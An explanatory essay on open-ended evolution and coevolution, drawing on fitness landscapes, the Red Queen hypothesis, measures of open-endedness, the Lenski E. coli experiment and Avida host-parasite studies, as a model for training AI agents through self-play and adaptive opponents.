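# Open-ended evolution and coevolution as a model for training AI agents

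## Evolution, coevolution and the training of agents

Open-ended evolution is an evolutionary process that keeps producing new and significant kinds of things. Life on Earth is the standard example, since new species still appear after several billion years. One explanation is coevolution, in which two or more evolving populations each alter the selection acting on the others, so that none faces the same problem for long. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried for decades to apply this mechanism to programs. They train an agent, a program that observes its situation and chooses actions, against opponents or on tasks that change as the agent improves. They hope the agent will keep acquiring abilities that nobody specified in advance.

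### Selection and the fitness landscape

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument for natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do. While these conditions hold, the population will change over the generations. Selection does not require genes or a struggle over scarce food. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one of them divides faster. Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heredity may evolve, and a computer program that makes imperfect copies of itself meets that description.

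RNA in a test tube can also evolve by natural selection. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added RNA as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and the mutants that copied faster took over the tube. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both took 1.0 minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its environment.

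Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, and biologists have used it since to picture evolution. It maps each possible genotype (an organism's genetic sequence) to its reproductive success, shown as height, and places genotypes one mutation apart next to each other. A population climbs because mutants slightly higher up leave more offspring. It stops at a peak, a genotype whose neighbours are all lower. A much higher peak may exist elsewhere, but the path to it can lead through a valley of less successful genotypes, and selection removes the mutants that start the descent. A small population may still drift across the valley by chance.

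How much this matters depends on the shape of the landscape, and biologists can now measure small parts of it. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied three proteins that control genes in the bacterium *E. coli* by attaching to short stretches of DNA. They varied eight positions in the DNA site, which gives $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible sequences, and measured how strongly each protein shut down a neighbouring gene. After quality checks, they had usable measurements for more than 30,000 sequences per protein. Each of the three landscapes had over 2,000 peaks. In simulations of populations climbing by single mutations, only about 10% reached a peak of strong control, and populations starting from the same sequence could end on different peaks. Height in these landscapes is strength of control, which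 corresponds to fitness only where strong control benefits the cell. Comparable landscapes in organisms with more complex cells look much smoother, so a population's chance of getting stuck varies widely.

Even on a smooth fitness landscape, hill climbing stops at the peak. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes the older view of evolution as this kind of hill climbing. Climate and terrain usually change slowly compared with the organisms living in them, so biologists expected adaptation to slow to a halt near the best available form and resume only when conditions changed.

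### Coevolution

Evolution in one species can change what another needs to survive. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) gives the example of a prey animal that becomes faster or harder to see, so its predator then needs more speed or better sight. Each improvement involves a trade-off.

In an example with invented numbers, foxes that hunt hares run at 50 km/h. Faster hares need more food, say to grow longer legs, so the best speed for a hare is slightly above 50. Foxes catch the slower hares, while much faster hares need extra food for speed they don't use. The hares evolve to this fitness peak. The fastest foxes then eat best, and over many generations foxes reach 55. The hares have not changed, but they are now below their peak, which has moved to just above 55. When they evolve toward it, they move the foxes' peak in turn.

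A species on a fixed fitness landscape climbs $f(x)$, where $x$ is its genotype. Two coevolving species climb $f(x, y)$ and $g(y, x)$, so a change in $y$ can alter the fitness of every $x$. Solé describes a 1991 model by Stuart Kauffman and Sönke Johnsen in which many species coevolve this way. Each species' genome is a string of bits, and mutations move it uphill on its own landscape. The landscapes are coupled, so a change in one species can spread through the others.

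None of this guarantees that coevolution will continue indefinitely. Foxes and hares are a rather poor example, because selection is stronger on the hare, which dies if it is caught, than on the fox, which only misses a meal if it fails. Brockhurst and colleagues expect such unequal pairs to have limited potential for continual coevolution, except when the prey can hurt the predator, as with the poisonous newts that some garter snakes eat. They also expect species that only compete for the same resource to diverge in their habits, which weakens the selection they exert on each other. An arms race can end because one side dies out or because both sides reach a stable balance.

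### The Red Queen hypothesis

People often cite the Red Queen hypothesis as the theory of evolutionary arms races. Leigh Van Valen, an American evolutionary biologist, proposed it in 1973 to explain a pattern in extinctions.

Van Valen took groups of related organisms from the fossil record and plotted how many lineages in each had survived to a given age. On a logarithmic scale the points tended to fall on a straight line. That is the signature of a constant risk,

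$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of lineages at the start, $N(t)$ the number left after time $t$, and $\lambda$ the extinction rate. If half of a group disappears in the first five million years, half of the remainder disappears in the next five. The rate could differ between groups (early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones), but within a group an old lineage was no safer than a young one. Van Valen called this the law of constant extinction.

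If adaptation makes organisms better at surviving, a lineage with ten million years of adaptation behind it should survive better than a younger one. Van Valen argued that it does not because the surroundings of each species consist largely of other species, which are adapting too. One species' gain is a loss for others that live in similar ways, and over time the gains and losses roughly cancel. The name "Red Queen hypothesis" comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country one must run as fast as one can just to stay in place. The species compete for energy, and in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* Van Valen preferred to define fitness by the energy available to a group for expansion rather than by number of offspring.

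Readers sometimes take the Red Queen hypothesis as a theory of progress, and sometimes as a denial of it. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* gives Van Valen's view as one on which no group ever became better relative to any other. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a close reading of the 1973 paper on Occam's Typewriter, points out that the paper allowed for species to improve over time. The two statements are compatible, because today's hares might easily outrun their ancestors and still lose as many of their number to today's foxes. Similarly, when a program wins half its games against an improving opponent, the win rate alone does not show whether the program has improved.

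Tests of the extinction law have had mixed results. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it species by species on fossil mammals and found convincingly straight lines, as the law predicts, for the six largest orders, though some smaller orders departed from the pattern. In marine fossils, older genera (groups of closely related species) survive extinction events better than younger ones, which contradicts a constant risk. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, modelled this finding by giving each genus a toughness that is fixed from birth and luck that is redrawn at every extinction event. With a single fitted parameter, the model's survival probabilities correlated at 0.95 with those in the fossil record. Letting genera grow tougher with age improved the fit only marginally. On this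 account, old genera are safer because the fragile ones have already died out, and there is no sign in the data that genera generally improve with age.

This evidence counts against the law, but less clearly against the mechanism. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, had already argued that the Red Queen hypothesis can accommodate a higher extinction rate among young species, for example because young populations occupy small areas. Solé reports a proposal that rivalry between organisms dominates over short periods, while climate and geology matter more over long ones. AI researchers have borrowed the part about short periods, the idea that enemies keep each other adapting. The best support for this idea comes from experiments on viruses, parasites and their hosts, and the idea does not depend on how long fossil genera last.

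### How an AI agent learns

Most current agents are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights. The usual method is gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

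$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the error (the "loss") and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this update an enormous number of times.

The first and longest stage of training a language model is usually pretraining. The network reads a huge amount of text and at each point predicts the next word or piece of a word. The loss is high when it gave the actual next piece a low probability. Lowering the loss requires learning grammar and facts, and at times something close to reasoning, so the network acquires a broad base of ability. But at this stage it has been trained only to continue text, not to carry out tasks such as winning a game or repairing a program.

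In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and an evaluator scores the outcome with a number called the reward. The evaluator may be a test, a rule, a person or another model. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. Developers of language-model agents generally apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, whereas many game-playing agents have started with random weights and learned from reward alone.

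One common version compares several attempts at the same task and scores each by its reward minus the average. Suppose an agent tries a mathematics problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Gradient steps then make the successful lines of work more probable and the others less so. After enough training, the agent succeeds eight times out of eight, every attempt scores 0, and the weights stop changing. The same happens if all eight attempts fail. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average squared score is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

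The resemblance to a population sitting on its peak is real, though the two processes get there differently.

| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genotypes across a population, through mutation and recombination | The weights of (usually) one network from step to step; in reinforcement learning, also its attempts at a task |
| What passes on | Genes, with occasional copying errors | All the current weights, plus the latest adjustment |
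| What decides survival | How many offspring each type leaves in its environment | Nothing lives or dies; the loss or reward sets the direction in which each weight moves |

Mutations arise whether or not they help the organism. Most mutants are no better than their parents, and selection keeps the better ones as the rest die out. A gradient shows in advance which way to adjust every weight, so it can train networks far too large for random changes to improve with a practical amount of computation. But ordinary gradient training adjusts a single network, so it has no counterpart to the variety in a population of organisms unless designers train several networks. Some do, and others use selection directly through evolutionary algorithms, which copy programs with random changes, score the copies and keep the better ones. These algorithms fully satisfy Lewontin's three conditions, and designers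 often combine them with gradient training inside each copy.

Whichever method designers choose, an agent has nothing more to learn from a fixed task once it has mastered it, as in the mathematics example. People can write harder tasks for as long as they can think of them and tell whether the agent has succeeded. Designers can instead follow the model of coevolution and get the difficulty from something that adapts, such as an opponent that trains on its own defeats or a program that invents new problems as the agent solves the old ones. In self-play, the best-known arrangement, the opponent is a copy or past version of the agent. It is much less clear that any of this produces variety. The hares and foxes above both became faster, but there was still only one kind of each. Can adaptive opponents and tasks keep an agent learning, and will they make agents more varied as well as more able?

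## What counts as open-ended, and how it is measured

Most scientists regard life on Earth as open-ended, and nobody would say the same of a population stuck on a fitness peak. Whether the many systems in between count as open-ended depends on the definition.

The phrase "open-ended evolution" comes from artificial life, a field that studies living things by building imitations of them, mostly in software. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Kristian Lindgren in 1991 and to Thomas Ray, whose Tierra was a world of self-copying programs. In 2000 Mark Bedau and colleagues listed open-ended evolution among the field's grand challenges. By then several definitions existed. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry required that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in any plausible population. Tim Taylor required that new forms keep evolving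 rather than settle into a stable state, and a later definition required that complexity be able to rise indefinitely. These requirements are very different. For example, a pack of cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, far more than anyone will ever deal, but shuffling it doesn't produce increasing complexity.

### Grades of novelty

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, grades novelties by how much they change the description of a system. In a simulated world of virtual creatures, a limb of a new length is an exploratory novelty, because it only changes the value of a parameter already in the description. The first walk on legs, in a world where creatures had only slithered, is expansive, because it needs a new entry in the description but still falls under the existing concept of moving along the ground. The first flight is transformational,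 because it adds a new concept to the description. A system is open-ended in one of these senses if it keeps producing adaptive novelties of that grade, so hares and foxes that only evolve to run faster are open-ended in at most the exploratory sense.

Taylor builds on work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues but, unlike them, counts exploratory novelty as open-endedness, because a space of fixed size can still be too large to exhaust. A genome of 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ versions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Evolution must in theory run out of new versions, but in practice it will never come close to trying them all, and it may well get stuck on a fitness peak long before then.

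Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, list four things that a system might go on generating, which they call the Tokyo categories after a 2018 workshop:

- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions
- the evolution of evolvability, meaning changes in a lineage's capacity to produce useful variants
- major transitions, in which separate reproducers become parts of a larger one, as cells did in the first animals
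- semantic evolution, in which the meanings of elements change, as with the tags on web services

Packard and colleagues acknowledge that "interesting" is vague and subjective. But without that word, the list would include a very simple program by Arend Hintze that keeps producing new but statistically similar entities.

### Formal definitions

One way to define open-endedness is to compare a system with what it could have done in isolation. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) does this with cellular automata, rows of on-off cells that all update at every step according to a rule. A row of $w$ cells has $2^w$ possible patterns. Under a fixed rule each pattern determines the next, so once a pattern returns, everything after it repeats too. The row must therefore start repeating within $2^w$ steps, a limit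 called the Poincaré recurrence time. For a row of ten cells, the limit is 1,024 steps.

Adams and colleagues set two conditions for open-endedness. The system's sequence of patterns (or of rules) must not repeat within the recurrence time of an isolated system of the same size, and no isolated system with a fixed rule could have produced that sequence of patterns. For example, if pattern 6 is followed first by itself and then by pattern 4, the rule must have changed, because a fixed rule would always turn pattern 6 into the same pattern. By this definition, a finite deterministic system can be open-ended only if it interacts with its surroundings. They tried three ways of changing the rule. Making the changes depend on the current state of the row of cells worked best, and it was the only method that kept working as the rows got longer.

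These conditions do not depend on adaptation or usefulness. Neither does the measure that *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) proposes for networks of on-off switches. It is zero if the network settles into a single pattern of behaviour, and grows with the number and persistence of the distinct repeating loops the network passes through.

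*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which could be organisms, research papers or successive versions of a program. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts predicts a later one, $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if its artifacts are novel and learnable.

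Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any time $t$, a less predictable artifact is always still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Learnability means that a longer history makes any given future artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Random noise is not open-ended. At first, an observer of coin flips can learn whether the coin is fair. But given what the observer knows at any moment, the thousandth flip is no harder to predict than the hundredth, so the flips are never novel. Hughes and colleagues also consider a noisy television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. Each switch can surprise the observer, but watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so this system is not learnable.

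A clock that repeats every twelve hours also fails. Once the observer has learned the cycle, its loss is zero on every future reading, so no later reading can be more surprising than an earlier one.

Suppose a strong human Go player tries to predict the moves of successive versions of AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman level at the game. To use invented numbers, a player who has studied the first 10 versions mispredicts 40% of version 20's moves and 50% of version 30's, which plays more strangely. The versions are novel to this player because later ones are harder to predict. They are also learnable, because after studying five more versions the player mispredicts only 35% of version 20's moves. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, because people improved by studying its play while training kept producing versions that could beat them. Whether it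 counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play, and tracked only how often each version won against it, would find no version novel. A casual player would eventually stop learning from the games.

This definition still depends on what the observer finds interesting, because the loss function covers whatever the observer cares to predict. A student following a laboratory's papers, for example, will try to predict the methods and ignore the fonts. The observer must fix the loss function before seeing the system. Otherwise, the observer could choose one that ignores the artifacts and makes any system count as open-ended.

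By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because the model's output eventually stops surprising that observer. It may still seem open-ended to a person, who will forget the early material before reaching the end. Hughes and colleagues accept that the argument weakens if developers keep retraining the model on new data or if prompts supply new material.

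An agent can be surprising in learnable ways without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this objection and start from reward instead. They study bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action without knowing what each one pays, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Their "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about the hidden payoffs $\theta$ with which one can choose an action $A$ that earns $\rho$ on average:

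$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\,\ge\,\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

Here $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average payoff of the action and $I$ is the information the choice carries about the payoffs. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its reward grow in proportion to time. With eight slot machines, the bit-equivalent never exceeds three bits, because three bits are enough to identify the best machine, however much it pays. With infinitely many unrelated machines, it grows at most logarithmically with time, which is still too slow to count as open-ended.

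Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that meets their definition. It has infinitely many switches, each of which adds a hidden amount to the reward when it is on, and roughly five in six of these amounts are negative. The agent may turn on any finite set of switches, so to earn more it must keep learning about new ones. The environment stays open-ended even if the only rewards are 0 and 1. Their definition comes closest of all these to what agent designers want, but so far it covers only bandits, where an action has no lasting effect on the situation.

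### Counting what persists in a population

A researcher with a running population still needs something to count. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, count how long things last, on the reasoning that useful innovations persist. They first choose the components to follow, such as genotypes or families of species. Each component $i$ gets a counter $a_i(t)$ that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Diversity $D(t)$ is the number of components present, and mean activity is

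$$\bar A(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t).$$

A third statistic, new activity, covers only the components whose counters have just climbed high enough to suggest that they are useful.

A component may also last through luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore give each simulation a "neutral shadow", a second population with the same mutation rate and with births and deaths at the same times. The program chooses at random which members of the shadow reproduce and which die, so no genotype there lasts because it is better. Subtracting the shadow's activity from the simulation's leaves the part due to selection. The threshold for new activity is the counter value that is equally likely in both populations. In one run it was about 210,000 time steps.

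The results for the fossil record and for Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, fell into three classes.

| Class of activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
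| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil families since the Cambrian |

Echo never reached the unbounded class, whatever its settings. The fossil result is less certain than it appears in the table. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

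Persistence is a questionable sign of innovation. *The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, points out that a single genotype's counter will rise forever if selection keeps the genotype unchanged. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of artificial life in a continuous cellular automaton, avoids this by using a version of the statistics in which a component's counter rises only while the component's share of the population is growing.

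Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure four aspects of it. Shadow runs are hard to build for many systems, so the team uses a simpler filter, which counts a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. In an asexual population of $N$ individuals without selection, chance alone typically takes about $2N$ generations to leave every survivor with one common ancestor, so a shorter filter will pass some lineages that survived only by luck.

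Suppose types A and B pass the filter at one check, B and C at the next, and A and B at the third. Change counts the types that were absent at the previous check, so at the third check it is 1. Novelty counts types that have never passed before, so it is 0. A population that keeps returning to old strategies can therefore show high change but no novelty. To measure complexity, the researcher disables the sites in each genome one at a time and counts those whose loss lowers fitness. Complexity is the highest count for any genome. This makes fragile genomes look more complex than robust ones, whose parts can compensate for each other. Ecology is the Shannon entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of type $c$. Two equally common types give 1 bit, and four give 2.

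### Foundation models as observers

Some simulations produce moving patterns with no obvious components to count, though a person watching can easily tell whether anything new is happening. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, replace that person with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Their method, ASAL, mainly uses CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the internet. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content tend to get similar embeddings. ASAL takes snapshots $z_T$ of a simulation in this form and compares each with the most similar earlier one:

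$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T'<T}\langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\right].$$

A low value means that the simulation keeps showing things unlike anything it showed before.

Kumar and colleagues used their ASAL score to rate the open-endedness of all 262,144 cellular automata in the family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging, but it is a weak check on the score because the top 5% includes about 13,000 automata. In a separate search for varied simulations, comparing embeddings produced variety that looked much more meaningful to people than comparing raw pixels did. ASAL's score does not measure learnability, so it relies on CLIP to give different screens of static similar embeddings.

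High scores of this kind do not guarantee interesting variety. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among mutants and branching from each other's results. They replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take in both images and text. They judged the human collection more evocative and diverse, and tried to measure the difference, partly by how widely each collection spread out in embedding space. The models' choices scored 0.614 for visual spread, and random choices scored 0.612. Giving the models a pool of 1,000 personality traits raised the score to 0.665, but nondescript and noisy images became more common. A separate measure of how well the pictures depicted 1,824 everyday things did distinguish the models' choices from random ones, at 0.087 against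 0.080.

### Observers and finite runs

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham have argued against trying to measure open-endedness at all. According to *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), they argue that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined beforehand. For example, activity statistics for single cells would not directly detect the first animal. Bedau and colleagues concede this, but expect such a large innovation to show up indirectly, as a burst of new cell types. Packard and colleagues describe another approach, in which a learning algorithm reads a stream of patents and identifies new clusters of technology as they form, so nobody has to list them in advance. But the algorithm is itself an observer, and a different one might find different clusters.

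Hughes and colleagues accept that open-endedness depends on the observer, but argue that it becomes testable once someone specifies the observer. For example, one can measure how well Go players predict a program's moves. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation by its simplicity. This second argument is much weaker, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and an expert and a beginner will keep disagreeing over any realistic period. The first argument is probably enough for training agents, since designers usually know whose judgement they care about.

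Even with a chosen observer, no finite record can show that a system is open-ended, because the same record would fit a system that continues forever and one that stops tomorrow. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity $f$ unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time $t$, does not approach zero as $t$ goes to infinity. No experiment can observe that limit. The test is also stricter than the word "unbounded" suggests, because diversity that grew forever in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ would count as bounded.

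Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best fit has an upper limit. When researchers did this for the fitness of *E. coli* in a laboratory experiment of more than 60,000 generations, a curve with no upper limit fit best. This method is better than judging a graph by eye, but it is still extrapolation, and a curve with a distant upper limit can look almost the same over the observed range. Adams and colleagues face the same difficulty because the recurrence time of a large system can exceed the age of the universe. They instead check whether the system behaves in a way that would be impossible for an isolated system.

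Hughes and colleagues suggest stating the time horizon over which a system is open-ended. For example, they call AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated 3D tasks, finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one month, because its new abilities began to level off after about that much training.

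## How an evolving opponent produces new abilities

Evolution can make organisms more complex even when nothing favours complexity, and it can keep improving a population that has no opponents. To credit an opponent with a new ability, researchers therefore need to show that the ability would have been less likely to evolve without the opponent.

### Evolution without an enemy

Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, compared the history of complexity to a drunkard's walk. A drunkard staggering at random outside a pub eventually reaches the kerb without aiming for it, because the pub wall blocks the other direction. According to *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, Gould argued that life began at a "left wall" of simplicity. Lineages had almost no room to become simpler, so those that wandered far became more complex.

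Suppose many drunkards start at the wall and each step is equally likely to be towards or away from it. After $n$ steps, their average distance from the wall is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ steps, which is 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. The average keeps rising, though more and more slowly, and most of the drunkards are still fairly near the wall. Gould likewise pointed out that bacteria are still the most common form of life. *Evolution and Complexity* (Miconi, 2008) also concluded that the growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as a passive trend of this kind.

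Fitness can also keep rising without an enemy. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began evolving *E. coli* in twelve flasks of glucose medium. Every day since, apart from a few pauses, someone has moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them to compete against their descendants. In *Return of the coli* (2025), Jeffrey Barrick, who now runs the experiment, reported restarting it in September 2025 at 82,000 generations.

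Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions to find out whether the bacteria were still improving. They took samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, grew each in a flask with a rival strain, and defined fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates. Earlier work had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations:

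$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}.$$

Here $w$ is fitness relative to the original bacteria and $t$ is the number of generations. The first curve levels off at about 1.70, while the second has no upper limit. For the last 20,000 generations, the first predicted a gain of 1.3% and the second a gain of 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations the team could test had improved. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the older competitions with a different measure of fitness, which changed the ranking of the populations but not the long-term trend.

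These gains appear only in competition with a rival in the same flask. *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. Much of the improvement also comes from doing the same thing better. For instance, the original bacteria took about an hour to start growing after each transfer, whereas their descendants start almost at once.

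The clearest new ability appeared after about 31,000 generations, when bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate. Citrate had been in the medium from the start, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (McDonald, 2019) explains that the change depended on earlier mutations, which arose within the first 20,000 generations and had no obvious connection to citrate. Bacteria can therefore improve steadily, and even occasionally gain a new ability, without an enemy, though this ability took 15 years to appear and did so in only one of twelve flasks.

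Some coevolution happens even in the flasks. Lenski expected each successful mutant to drive its competitors extinct, but several branches often coexisted for long periods. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that, for five mutations that spread early in the experiment, the benefit to the bacteria depended on how common the mutation already was. Bacteria also change the environment for each other by consuming nutrients and releasing waste, so only what the researchers put into the flask stays constant.

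### Digital hosts and parasites

Avida is a software world of short programs that copy themselves. Copying introduces mutations, and the programs compete for processor time. Researchers can rerun Avida many times with and without an enemy and measure complexity exactly. To get the resources it needs to reproduce, a program must perform a logic function on binary numbers. The instruction set includes only one such function, NAND, which takes two bits and returns 0 only if both are 1. Programs must build all the others from it. NOT takes one NAND, with the same bit as both inputs, and AND takes two, because it is a NAND followed by a NOT. The hardest of the nine functions is EQU, which returns 1 when its two bits match. It takes five NANDs, and even the shortest program for it needs nearly 20 instructions that work together.

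In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues added parasites, which are also self-copying programs. A parasite can infect a host if they perform at least one function in common, and it then takes 80% of the host's processor time. For example, a parasite that performs NOT and AND can infect a host that performs only AND, but a parasite that performs NOT and OR can't. All nine functions gave hosts access to the same resource, with no bonus for harder ones. The team measured a host's complexity as the minimum number of NANDs needed for its hardest function, and averaged this over the population.

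Every run started with a host that could perform only NOT. In 50 runs the hosts evolved alone, and in another 50 they coevolved with parasites that also started with NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the populations without them. Average complexity rose a little in the hosts that evolved alone, much as it would in a random walk that starts at its lower limit. A working host could not be simpler than one that performed NOT, but mutants with harder functions could survive even though they gained nothing from them.

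The infection rule gives a harder function no special protection, so "arms race" doesn't quite describe this process. NOT protects a host from a parasite that performs only EQU as well as EQU protects a host from a parasite that performs only NOT. The first new function to evolve was nearly always NAND, which is no harder than NOT. In principle, hosts and parasites could have alternated between these two functions forever.

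According to Zaman and colleagues, the parasites prevented this by becoming generalists. Suppose hosts escape parasites by switching from NOT to NAND. If the parasites replace NOT with NAND, the hosts can return to NOT. But if the parasites add NAND and keep NOT, the hosts need a third function. By the later stages, parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. Each extra function lets a parasite infect more hosts but exposes a host to more parasites. Rare host types also tended to survive because few parasites targeted them (negative frequency-dependent selection), so parasites that could infect many types did well.

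The parasite population therefore retained what Zaman and colleagues call a memory of past hosts, meaning the functions that parasites still carry from earlier infections. Once the parasites cover the simple functions, a host will probably need a more complex one to escape. To check this, the team calculated what share of the parasites would be unable to infect a host that performed only a given function. As the runs went on, the functions that protected hosts against the most parasites were increasingly the complex ones, so the peak of the hosts' fitness landscape had moved towards complexity.

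### Testing the explanation

Hosts needed continued pressure from parasites to maintain their higher level of complexity. To test whether parasites only helped hosts discover complex functions, which the hosts would then keep without them, Zaman and colleagues repeated the coevolution runs but deleted all the parasites halfway through. These hosts ended up much less complex than hosts that kept their parasites, though still more complex than hosts that had never had any.

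In what the team called the challenge experiment, alternating defence and attack without evolving populations produced hosts no more complex than those in the runs without parasites. The researchers generated mutants of a single host until one resisted the current parasite, then mutants of that parasite until one could infect the new host, and continued for up to 50 rounds. Each parasite needed to infect only the latest host, so it gained little by keeping its older functions. This fits the memory explanation, but the researchers also removed competition among the hosts by picking a resistant mutant at random, so this experiment alone cannot show that the lack of memory caused the result.

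The frozen treatment kept a varied set of parasites but stopped them from evolving. New host populations, again starting from NOT, faced the mixture of parasites from the halfway point of an earlier run. Whenever a parasite reproduced, the software gave its offspring a genotype drawn at random from that mixture. The hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve. A varied set of capable parasites therefore explained only part of the increase in complexity.

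The replayed treatment tested whether hosts simply need an environment that keeps changing. The parasite mixture changed every 1,000 time units, as it had in an earlier coevolution run, but the parasites did not respond to the hosts now in front of them. Complexity was again higher than without parasites but lower than with coevolution, so change alone was not enough. Part of the shortfall may come from having no parasites at all for some of the time, since the replayed parasites died out in 30 populations, compared with 12 in the original runs. These extinctions are arguably also a result of the parasites' inability to respond, which makes them easier for hosts to get rid of.

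Parasites that can infect the currently common hosts multiply, so a coevolving parasite population changes in response to the hosts. When hosts switch to a new function, parasites that perform it soon become more common, and selection again favors hosts that switch to a safe function.

The parasites also helped separate host lineages coexist for longer. Avida records every birth, so the researchers could trace all the surviving hosts back to their most recent common ancestor. Without parasites, this ancestor typically lived 70% of the way through the run, so its descendants had since replaced every other lineage. In the 38 runs in which parasites survived to the end, it typically lived only 3% of the way through, so separate lineages had coexisted for nearly the whole run.

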